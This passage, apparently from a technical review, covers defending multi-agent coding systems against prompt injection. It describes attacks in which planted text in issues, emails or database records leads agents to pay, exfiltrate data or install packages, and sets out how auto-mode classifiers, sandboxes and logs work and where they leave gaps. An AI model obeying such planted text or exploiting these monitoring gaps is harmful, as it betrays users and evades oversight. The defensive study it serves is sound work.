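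In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The orchestrator passes the instruction to a finance subagent but omits the read-only limit, and the payment service accepts the subagent's valid credential. A grant derived from the user's request would have stopped the payment, because summarising invoices requires only read access.

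The proposed solutions largely agree that a system should keep the record of the delegation chain, reduce authority at each handoff, tie that authority to a task, and leave evidence for an audit. But Surapani and colleagues caution against treating this as an established consensus, describing it as "a shared design intuition among a small number of early sources". Their review drew on 89 sources from about 180 candidates, and many of the agent-specific designs in it are proposals that haven't been widely deployed. The agreement is reassuring because the underlying principles, such as least privilege, are decades old, but it does not show that the new token formats work in large organisations.

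The proposals also do not explain how to specify a task's limits so that software can enforce them and a person can understand them. For example, it is unclear from "Fix the parser bug" whether the task includes changing a package. The coder's credential above resolves this case by prohibiting new packages unless the developer agrees, but a developer cannot anticipate every choice an agent will make.

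### Checking every action

A credential limits an agent only if something checks it when the agent acts. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of tool as a proposal that ordinary code must approve.

A check inside the harness has access to the task, the agent's earlier actions and the arguments of each call, but it may miss actions that bypass the harness, such as those of a program the agent starts from a shell. A check at the code host covers every attempt to push, but often has only the name of the credential's holder. A team should therefore check at both places and send the host the delegation record. A sandbox helps protect files and network access, but it cannot determine whether a deployment is part of the developer's task.

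Muruaga's system requires six conditions for each action:

1. The agent has a verified identity in the delegation chain.
2. The action is within its grant and budget, and does not complete a prohibited combination with earlier actions.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. A high-impact action has its own approval.
5. The system can write the decision to the log.
6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start.

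The rule on combinations addresses a weakness of ordinary permissions. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to send messages outside the company, but doing both in one session can leak data. The check therefore needs a history of the whole session, including the actions of all subagents. It must also process requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents working in parallel could each pass the check before the other's action is recorded.

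Muruaga tested this rule on 544 data-stealing cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. All succeeded without the check and none with it. Removing one prohibited pair from the rules let 39.9% succeed, so the protection depends heavily on a complete list. In a test on the AgentDojo benchmark, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly to simulate a model already following the attacker's instructions. The check cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks manipulating records such as calendar entries from 90.5% to 12.1%. Muruaga, an independent researcher, was testing his own system with rules he wrote for these benchmarks.

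Checking every action adds little delay in most coding work. Muruaga measured 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of checks on an idle machine, without network traffic. Lee and Lee (2026) study data sharing between organisations in *Subjects, Not Authors*. Their system looked up the current agreement over a network for every action, which added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call and roughly a second to a plan of fifty steps. Saving each decision for five seconds removed nearly all the delay, but the system then permitted 99 more actions after they had withdrawn permission. A coding agent that waits minutes for tests can make a fresh check before each push or deployment with little added delay.

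### A test with four agents

An experiment from September 2026 shows what a check can do after an earlier agent has failed. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a Supervisor, written as ordinary code, passes each task along in a fixed order. A Researcher gathers information, a Validator decides whether to approve the task, and an Executor carries it out. The Executor worked on a real database of headers from 1,000 emails in the Enron collection, so an unsafe action could change actual records.

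Safin and colleagues used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action. They ran each condition with three random seeds, for 180 trials. Every agent that used a language model ran on a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4.

Under the defence, the Executor acted only if two checks passed. The first required a signed, single-use token showing that the Validator had approved the particular task. The second, a separate policy check, decided whether the proposed action was permissible without relying on the Validator's judgement or reading any retrieved document.

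Safin and colleagues tried two attacks. In memory poisoning, the attacker had the secret key for signing tokens and replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval without calling the model. In the other, which they call agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document claiming that somebody had already approved the task, and the Validator read the resulting summary.

Three measures describe the results. The unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out. The false positive rate is the share of safe tasks that the system blocked. The Judgment Bypass Rate, which Safin and colleagues introduce, is

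JBR = *N*<sub>b</sub> / *N*<sub>a</sub>

where *N*<sub>a</sub> is the number of unsafe tasks under attack and *N*<sub>b</sub> the number in which the attack bypassed the Validator's review. It can be high even when nothing harmful happens, which reveals a failed review that a later check has hidden.

| Attack | Token and policy check | Unsafe action rate | False positive rate | Judgment Bypass Rate |
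|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |

Under memory poisoning, the forged approval got past review in every trial. The Executor carried out every unsafe task without the defence and none with it. The attack was designed to replace the model's review, so the experiment shows what happens after a reviewer fails, but the 100% bypass rate doesn't measure how often the model would fail as a reviewer.

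Safin and colleagues then tested the two parts separately, using one seed and 60 trials for each condition. The signed token alone gave the same result as no defence, and the policy check alone gave the same result as both parts together. This is expected when the attacker has the key and can sign anything. They did not test an attacker without the key, whose forgeries the signature should prevent. In the bug fix, a signature could prove that a request came from the orchestrator, but the releaser would still need a separate rule about which commits it may deploy. No agent should be able to read the signing key or edit that rule.

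The policy check first used a policy that copied the correct answer for each task, so its perfect score showed that it enforced the policy, not that it could recognise an unsafe task. Safin and colleagues then repeated the attacks with a list of permitted actions and resources that they wrote by hand without using the answers, and the unsafe action rate stayed at zero. However, they also wrote the tasks, and the list agreed with the correct answer on all 60, so this test could not reveal the omissions that a real policy will contain.

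Agent hijacking caused no unsafe action even without the defence, so this part of the experiment cannot show whether authorisation stops such attacks. The attack did harm legitimate work, because the false approval led the Validator to reject about half of the safe tasks as suspicious. The false positive rate was 59.3% without the defence and 49.1% with it (95% confidence interval 28.1% to 70.0%). The defence did not cause this drop, because it can only block tasks the Validator has approved.

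To reduce this loss, Safin and colleagues added an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer was another call to the same model, told to find and remove claims that somebody had already approved the task. The false positive rate fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, and the share of safe tasks that finished rose from 50.9% to 92.6%. The Observer removed the false claim in 97.2% of the attacked trials and, in a separate test, removed nothing from clean documents.

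Once the suspicious claim was gone, the Validator also approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), up from none. The policy check blocked all three. Safin and colleagues therefore class the Observer as a way to keep the system useful, not as a security control. The Observer's success also depended on an obvious injection that asserted approval, confidence and a source. A subtler document might get past both the Observer and the Validator, but the study tested only one model in one arrangement of agents, so it can't estimate how often.

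### Misuse within the grant

A narrow credential does not stop an agent from doing the wrong thing with an action it is allowed to perform. If the developer approves package B without noticing that it is malicious, every later step will still be within the permissions granted for it.

In Muruaga's InjecAgent test, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded, because each needed only one action within the agent's grant. In the AgentDojo test, 18 of 609 attacks did. Fourteen used the same kind of action as the user's real task, such as creating a calendar event when the user had asked for one. The other four succeeded because the rules left out a combination that should have been prohibited. More detailed checks on each call's arguments would stop some of these attacks, for instance by limiting whom the agent may invite, but they would not help when the argument is also plausible, as a package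 name would be.

A parent agent can also pass on information without passing on permission to access it. Lee and Lee describe a parent that lawfully holds data its subagent may not request, and that can paste the data into the subagent's prompt. The subagent's credential limits what it can obtain from the data service, but not what it learns from its parent. Lee and Lee identify this as a weakness of their own design and have not evaluated the design on this point.

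The same could happen in the bug fix. If the orchestrator reads a file of customer records and includes a few lines in the researcher's next task, the researcher can send those lines to a website in a permitted web request. A rule against combining confidential reads with outside requests might stop this, provided it covers the whole session and somebody has marked the file confidential. Otherwise, the only protection is to keep agents that hold sensitive data from passing it to agents that can reach the internet.

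Narrowing is still useful despite this limit. The coder in the example may still write a bad fix, but it cannot delete another repository or publish a release by itself. An organisation can then focus its scrutiny on the few actions each agent can take.

### The cost of detailed policies

Somebody must write these rules and keep them correct as tools change. The domains Muruaga tested needed a modest number of rules. For office work, he sorted 32 tools into eight types of action, with seven prohibited pairs and eight longer prohibited sequences. The number of rules grows with the outcomes an organisation wants to prevent, not directly with the number of tools. But someone has to classify every new tool, and a wrong classification can remove the protection even if no rule changes.

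The rules also interfere with legitimate work, enough that many teams would be tempted to switch the checks off. Across 949 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on the user's tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system enforced every condition and refused any action that needed approval. With simulated human approval, it fell by 8.6 points. In the banking tests, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under the stricter setup.

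Changes to a policy need review too, since an agent may draft them. Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to a data-sharing policy and calculated the effect of each. Six edits changed only the sensitivity label of a data field, not the policy text. All six changed who could read the data, but a filter that compared only the text missed them. In a codebase, someone can similarly weaken a rule that protects "secret" files by relabelling a file.

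A filter with a narrow definition of risky changes also missed 33 of the 69 policy-text edits that had a real effect. A broader definition caught all 69 but flagged 15 harmless edits as well. In a simulation based on an earlier set of drafts, a central review team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 organisations. That ratio comes from a network of companies exchanging trade documents, so it does not predict the workload of a software team. In either setting, though, a reviewer who sees too many requests will approve them without reading. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent prompts also lead people to grant broad permissions just to stop being asked.

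These drawbacks are a good reason not to write detailed rules for everything. A team can begin with the few actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a package, pushing to the main branch, deploying and changing the agents' own settings. Each needs a short list of who may do it, what they may do it to and who must approve it first. Reading and editing inside a sandbox can run under broader rules, because a mistake there is usually easy to reverse. Files that contain secrets or personal data are the exception, because just reading them is enough to cause harm.

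## Separating agents that read untrusted text from agents that can do damage

A narrow credential limits what an agent can do after hostile text has misled it. An organisation can reduce the damage further by ensuring that agents that read a stranger's text hold no secrets and cannot change anything important. In the running example, the researcher would read the issue and the releaser would deploy. Nothing the stranger wrote would pass between them, which is the hardest condition to meet.

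### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit for each session, meaning a run that starts with a fresh context. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

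The worst attacks need an agent that reads hostile text, has access to something worth stealing or damaging, and can act on it. If a job needs all three abilities in one session, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta's hypothetical coding agent runs code on internal systems. It can access sensitive systems (B) and change them (C), so it must not process untrusted input (A). A filter removes any data whose authors the company does not trust, and people review the items it wrongly removes. An agent that fixes bugs reported by strangers cannot work this way, because it has to read their reports.

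In the example, the releaser has B and C. The researcher has A and C, because a web request can carry data out in its URL. If the repository is private, the researcher also has B and breaks the rule before it hands anything over. To comply, it would have to read the issue with access to either the web or the private code, but not both. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session, so the agent could search the web first, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens the private code.

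Meta does not claim that the rule covers an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and it warns that a person may confirm a request without reading it.

### Why splitting the job is not enough

Splitting the properties between agents doesn't satisfy the rule if the researcher's report is free text and parts of it reach the releaser, because the releaser then has A in addition to B and C. The relabelling at each handoff makes this worse, because the stranger's words then appear to come from the developer.

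*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the failure with three agents, each with a strong defence against prompt injection. A user asked the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. That agent and the orchestrator both kept to their original plans. The orchestrator then included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the message as its user's request and emailed the data to the outside address as well as sending the Slack message.

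They also prove a general result for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes orders only from its parent. They assume that a user can ask any agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. If the tree has at least two agents and one source of untrusted data, some user request will let that data change what a later agent does, even if every agent is secure by itself. The remedy is to restrict what the messages can contain. An auditor applying the Rule of Two should therefore count an agent as having A whenever free text in its input comes from an untrusted source, no matter how many agents have rewritten it.

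### A reader that returns only fixed fields

The simplest restriction is to let the agent that reads untrusted text answer only by filling in a form. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows four kinds of field, none of which can contain an instruction: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes or no, and a choice from a fixed list.

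Their bug-fixing system works in five steps:

1. A reader examines the bug report and a copy of the repository. It returns a category from a list of about fifty, the expected size of the fix, and a list of relevant code regions. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and a role, such as "suspected to contain the bug".
2. Ordinary code replaces each file number with a path from a list made before the reader started.
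3. A planner that has not seen the report explores a clean copy of the repository and writes three possible plans for the fix.
4. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. A coding agent receives the form and the chosen plan, and writes the fix in another clean copy.

The planner and the coding agent never receive any of the report's text, so an instruction in it cannot reach them. This guarantee assumes that the repository contains no planted instructions, that the designers chose the fixed lists carefully, that the lists of regions are too short to encode a message in their numbers, and that the reader has no other way to send text. The reader in this system could run shell commands in an isolated container, which makes it harder to secure than a reader without tools. A reader that shares a working copy with the coding agent could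 leave text in a file for that agent to find.

Jacob and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 180 real GitHub issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The attack added a line to each bug report instructing the agent to create an unrelated file. It succeeded in 98.9% of runs against an ordinary agent and in none against the protected one. With the protection, the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, a loss of about a third. The same approach did not reduce performance in their tests of a shopping agent and a calendar agent, where review scores and time slots fit easily into fixed fields. Newer models may infer more from the code alone, but they still won't have the details that the fixed fields leave out.

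### The bug fix with fixed fields

In the running example, the researcher's report becomes a record with three fields:

```
{ "file": 212, "error": "E104", "line": 88 }
```

The harness checks that file 212 exists and has at least 88 lines, and that E104 is one of the project's own error codes. It then looks up the file's name and gives the record to the orchestrator. The name must come from the harness's list, because a name the researcher wrote would be free text.

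The record has no field for the stranger's advice to install package B, or for an instruction to push directly or read a secrets file, so the orchestrator cannot pass any of these to the coder. The orchestrator and the coder no longer read anything the stranger wrote, unless they receive the issue by another route.

The stranger can still influence where the coder looks. Suppose the project has 500 files, 40 error codes and no file longer than 2,000 lines. One record can then take at most

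500 × 40 × 2,000 = 40,000,000

different values, which is about 25 bits of information, or roughly three characters of ordinary text. That is enough to send the coder to the login code instead of the parser, where it may "repair" something that works. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not prevent this kind of deception. A limit of one record per issue keeps the stranger from sending a longer message in pieces.

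The coder also loses information it needs for some genuine bugs:

| What the stranger reports | What reaches the coder | Can the coder fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The parser stops with a known error at a known line | File, error code and line | Usually |
| The parser accepts a date it should reject | File and line | Only if the code or its tests show what should happen |
| The parser crashes on one unusual input | File, error code and line | Perhaps, but it cannot reproduce the crash |
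| Package A is faulty and package B is a sound replacement | The line that calls package A | Not by replacing it, unless the developer names package B |
| The parser needs a new option | Nothing useful | No |

A failing test would help the coder much more than a line number would. But a test is code, and the stranger may have influenced its names, comments and input data, so it counts as free text too.

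### A plan fixed before anyone reads the text

A second design lets an agent pass free text along but prevents the text from changing which actions the agent takes. The best-known version is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

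First, a planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a developer who wants a summary of a new issue, it might write:

```
issue = read_issue(4821)
summary = reading_model("Summarise this report", issue)
send_message("developer", summary)
```

Next, a program called an interpreter runs the plan line by line. It stores the issue in a variable that the planning model never sees, then passes the issue to the reading model, which has no tools. The reading model returns a summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable. If the issue contains an instruction to email a secret to somebody, the reading model may try to follow it, but it can only change the summary, because it has no tools and the plan has no step that sends an email.

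The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it can check these records against a policy and, for example, refuse to send a value to anyone not allowed to read it. This covers attacks that change the data passing through the plan without changing the plan itself.

The design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan, though it can influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes. This guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter traces every value correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the current interpreter can miss a dependency when an untrusted value determines whether a line of the plan runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that several features of Python make this tracing difficult.

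Because the plan exists before the agent acts, ordinary software can also check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a map of every order in which its steps could run, then test rules against it. A rule for the example might be

**AG**(deploy ⇒ approved)

where **AG** means "at every point on every possible path". A plan that could deploy without approval fails before any tool runs, and the planning model receives the offending path so that it can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

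#### CaMeL for several agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and all three agents in the job-applicant attack were using it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore built multi-CaMeL, which splits every message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model can read, and variables, which it cannot. Everything that came from a tool goes into the variables. For example, the orchestrator might send the instruction "Send the provided content to the recipient" and put the content in a variable. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

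They tested five models on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark that divides each job among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any added defence, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so this benchmark can no longer show much benefit for strong models. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large public contest.

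The drop in task completion was clearer. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because an agent discovered partway through that it needed a step its plan did not include. Sometimes a subagent could not find the requested data and returned something similar, and the parent's plan continued unchanged.

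Debugging involves this kind of discovery, since each test result affects what to look at next. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness for coding agents, points out that CaMeL's evaluation used web and email agents instead of coding work. The guarantee would also cover which tools the agent calls but not what new code does once it runs. If the reading model wrote the parser fix from the stranger's report, CaMeL would treat the fix as data, and the plan's next step would run it in the tests.

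Multi-CaMeL also covers only agents arranged in a tree. Sessions that message each other directly, as in Claude Code, have no single parent whose instructions count as trusted.

### Labels that follow the data

A third design lets the agent change its plan as it works but blocks certain actions once it has read untrusted text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called FIDES. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted file is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one file and Bob, Carl and Dana may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a text that draws on both.

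FIDES handles an untrusted tool result in four steps:

1. It stores the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the model's context remains trusted.
2. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing what it contains.
3. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a separate model without tools, which can be limited to answering yes or no or choosing from a list. It can also open the variable, but everything it decides afterwards is then untrusted.
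4. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy. A consequential action requires a trusted decision, and a message can go only to people who may read all the data in it.

If the labels and policies are right, untrusted text cannot directly cause a forbidden action. The proof covers direct flows of data, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. It also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

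In the 2025 tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies. Task completion fell from 75% to 59% on office tasks and from 93% to 48% on Slack tasks. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocked most of these by design. A coding agent that follows a repository's setup guide would have the same problem if the guide were labelled untrusted.

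These completion rates count every blocked action as a failure, although a person could approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many tasks an agent completes without asking for approval. Its agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks. Both models are old, so the comparison between designs is more informative than the absolute rates.

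Kolluri and colleagues also tested attacks planted in GitLab issues, a setting closer to the running example. Between 14.6% and 29.2% of these attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model, and none diverted Prudentia. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or vote for a post. Neither task requires understanding the issue, so Prudentia could leave the text hidden throughout.

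With labels, the stranger's issue starts out untrusted. Once the coder reads any free text from it, the commit is labeled untrusted too, and the policy check blocks the release until the developer approves it. The developer already approves releases in the example, so labels save no work there. They do save work when a colleague reports the bug, because a fix based only on trusted text stays trusted and can be released without approval.

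The labels must also survive each handoff. *SafeFlow* (2026) attaches them to tasks and messages and postpones hard-to-undo actions until it has checked the whole path from source to action. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of tracing between agents partly because it also helps identify the source of a compromise.

### When the coder needs the free text

Many teams will not accept losing a third of their bug fixes. They can fairly object that bug reports are written in prose because they have to describe what somebody expected and what happened instead. Several compromises give the coder more information, but each has a different weakness.

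The planner and judge that Jacob and colleagues use are already one such compromise. The judge reads the report, but its choice among three plans passes on less than two bits of information. That choice helps only when one of the plans is right, and the 45% success rate was measured with the judge in place.

The orchestrator could also ask a model without tools a few closed questions about the issue, such as whether the error began with the latest release. Each yes-or-no answer passes on one bit, so the harness should limit the number of questions. Costa and colleagues designed this feature but left it out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it. Those results therefore don't show how well it works.

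In Prudentia, the user can declare a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving each action. A developer could do the same with a short bug report. The harness must then show the developer exactly the text the agent will receive, including anything hidden on the web page, and later comments on the issue need their own approval. This works poorly for long reports with pasted logs, because people will approve them without reading them.

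The choice can also depend on who wrote the text, as in Meta's filter. The coder could receive reports from the project's maintainers in full and those from strangers through the form. This assumes that nobody has taken over a maintainer's account and that maintainers don't paste in text from elsewhere.

The remaining compromise is to let the coder read the whole issue but keep secrets and outside connections away from it. The coder produces only a proposed change, which the developer inspects before the releaser sees it. This is probably the best starting point for most teams, because it prevents few fixes and the developer reviews the change anyway. However, the stranger can still influence the code, and a reviewer may miss a subtle flaw. For login code, build scripts and anything that handles secrets, the form is the better choice, even though it leaves some bugs unfixed.

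### Containment below the model

Letting the coder read hostile text is acceptable only if its environment can limit the damage it might do. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, recommends that the operating system enforce the limits on coding agents. A harness can inspect a command before running it but can't control what the resulting process does, whereas operating system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

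The sandbox should allow outgoing connections only to a short list of known destinations, and ask the user before allowing any others. This makes it harder for an agent to send out source code or for an attacker to control the machine remotely. NVIDIA also recommends sending DNS lookups only to chosen servers, because a lookup can itself carry data. The coder and the releaser in the example should have separate lists, because the coder needs a package registry and the model service, while the releaser needs the code host and the deployment system.

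Some files outside the workspace, in the user's home folder, run automatically whenever a terminal or tool starts. An agent that can edit them can affect the machine long after its session ends. The company should keep a list of sensitive locations where agents may not write, even with the user's approval.

No agent should be able to change the files that configure agents, even those inside the workspace. The harness should not offer the user a button to allow such a change; a person should have to edit the file directly. These files include permission settings, instruction files, lists of MCP servers, and hooks (commands the harness runs at set moments). A harmful hook that reaches the shared repository can affect everyone who clones that repository.

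NVIDIA considers these three controls mandatory and recommends several others. It advises keeping secrets out of the sandbox's environment variables and files. For example, a small program outside the sandbox can add the credential to an approved request, so the agent can use it without holding it. NVIDIA also recommends running the sandbox in a virtual machine. An ordinary container shares its host's kernel, and a flaw there could let a process escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break through the hypervisor, the layer that separates the virtual machine from the host. The other recommendations are to ask for approval every time an agent wants an exception and to clear out old sandboxes before code and secrets build up in them.

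All five of these protections have to cover more than the agent's own process. NVIDIA warns that hooks and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. If the orchestrator calls another vendor's agent through such a server, that agent would also run outside the sandbox. The table shows what each protection has to cover.

| Control | Child processes, hooks and local MCP servers | Another vendor's agent on the same machine | Another vendor's agent in the cloud |
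|---|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Must apply to all of them | Must apply, with its own list of destinations | The vendor's limits apply, not the local ones |
| No writes outside the workspace | Must apply to all of them | Must apply | Give it a separate copy of the repository |
| Protected configuration | Must apply to all of them | Each agent's files need protection from the other | Reject or inspect any changes it returns to these files |
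| No secrets in the environment | Must apply, because child processes normally inherit the parent's variables | Must apply, with separate credentials | Send no secrets with the task |
| Virtual machine | Run them inside it | Run it inside, preferably in its own | Ask the vendor how it separates customers |

These controls, like narrow credentials, do not stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to perform. The coder could write a secret into the parser's code, and the releaser would publish it with the fix. Keeping secrets away from the coder prevents this more reliably than any network rule. NVIDIA's guidance also leaves it to the user to catch incorrect or manipulated code, so the developer still has to inspect each change.

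When an agent runs in another vendor's cloud, the organisation controls only what it sends the agent, which credentials it grants and what it accepts back. Unless the vendor can show which limits apply to that agent and to any agents it starts, the organisation should assume that everything it sends could leak, and should treat the agent's answer as untrusted text, like an issue filed by a stranger.

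## Monitoring handoffs and running agents

A sandbox and a narrow credential limit an agent's actions but don't record them. If the coder in the running example writes a secret into the parser's code, somebody has to notice and then work out which agent did it, on whose instructions, and after reading what.

### What the log must hold

To reconstruct a delegation chain, an auditor needs an identifier for each agent and its parent, the task as the agent received it, the sources it read, the authority it held, and every action and approval, all with times. A short log of the bug fix might look like this:

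```
10:02  orchestrator  parent: developer
                     task: "Fix the bug in issue 4821"
                     authority: read
10:03  researcher-1  parent: orchestrator
                     task: "Find the cause of issue 4821"
                     authority: read
10:05  researcher-1  read: issue 4821, comment 3, by stranger
10:09  researcher-1  report: "The fix is to replace A with B"
10:10  coder-1       parent: orchestrator
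                     task: "Replace A with B and run the tests"
                     authority: read, edit, test, packages in use
10:11  coder-1       action: install B      decision: ask
10:14  developer     approval: install B, for coder-1
10:21  coder-1       action: run tests      result: pass
10:28  developer     approval: release commit 7f3a
10:30  releaser-1    parent: orchestrator
                     task: "Deploy the tested fix"
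                     authority: push and deploy commit 7f3a
10:31  releaser-1    action: push 7f3a      decision: allow
```

| Field | Question it answers | Answer in this log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and parent | Who started this agent? | The orchestrator started all three subagents |
| Task as given | What did the parent ask for? | The coder's task names a package that the developer's request did not |
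| Sources read | Whose text could have influenced the agent? | A stranger's comment, four minutes before the report that recommends B |
| Authority | What could the agent have done? | The coder could not push, so a push under its name would mean a stolen or misconfigured credential |
| Action | What did the agent do? | It installed B and ran the tests |
| Approval | Who allowed the action, and what exactly did they allow? | The developer allowed B, and later one commit |

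The log shows that the researcher read the comment before writing the recommendation, but it does not prove that the comment caused the recommendation. For a single job, knowing that order is usually enough for an auditor to decide where to look.

Claude Code can supply much of this record. Anthropic's documentation page *Monitoring* describes how the harness exports metrics, events and optional traces through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what programs do. Anthropic says the full delegation chain shows up as one trace, with a subagent's model requests and tool calls beneath the parent's call that started it. If a program such as a release pipeline is recording its own trace when it starts Claude Code through Anthropic's development kit, the kit passes on that trace's identifier, so the pipeline's record can continue into the agent's. Tracing is still in beta, and its field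 names may change.

Claude Code also keeps a transcript of each subagent on the user's machine, with a small companion file. According to Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file*, the companion file holds the subagent's type, the parent's description of the task and the identifier of the call that started it. The identifier distinguishes subagents of the same type when an orchestrator starts several. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, describes a similar rule in OpenTelemetry, in which the calling agent records the call and the called agent records its own work under a unique name.

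Claude Code's default telemetry settings leave large gaps. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that a user or administrator has to turn telemetry on, and that it hides prompts and tool arguments unless someone changes two further settings. Without those changes, a log can show that the coder ran a shell command and whether a person or the harness approved it, but not which command it was. The events Niemi lists also omit the credentials a subagent holds, so a team has to get those from the service that issues them. Hooks can fill some gaps because their input identifies the subagent. However, belljun3395 found in *Claude Code Hook Payload Spec* that some hook events lack the permission mode, which the official specification includes in all of them.

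Full prompts and arguments will contain secrets and personal data, so fewer people should be able to read this log than can read the code. No agent should be able to write to it.

### How auto mode checks a handoff

Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented monitor that evaluates handoffs as they happen. It replaces most permission prompts with a classifier's decision. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that since version 2.1.283, new terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting specifies another mode.

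Auto mode lets tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review them through version control. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and every request to start a subagent. Narrow permissions that the user granted earlier still apply, but auto mode sets aside broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

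A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them. If a file or web page appears to contain planted instructions, the agent still receives the text, but the scanner adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should go back to what the user asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons through it before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage runs only on those it flags.

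At both stages, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's messages and reasoning so that the agent cannot argue for approval, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic tested other combinations, including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, where an agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

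When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. In an unattended session, it ends the process instead.

#### Why both ends need a check

The classifier runs when an agent delegates a task and again when the subagent returns its result. For example, if a developer mentioned only a bug and the orchestrator is about to tell a subagent to push a fix straight to the main branch, the classifier can compare the task with the developer's request and block the handoff. Once the subagent starts, the same instruction looks like it came from the developer.

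A check at delegation cannot catch what happens later. "Find the cause of issue 4821" is a harmless task, but the researcher may read an instruction in the issue and start searching for passwords. When the researcher finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness still delivers the report, but with a security warning at the top. This review cannot undo an action, so the classifier also has to judge the researcher's individual actions during the task.

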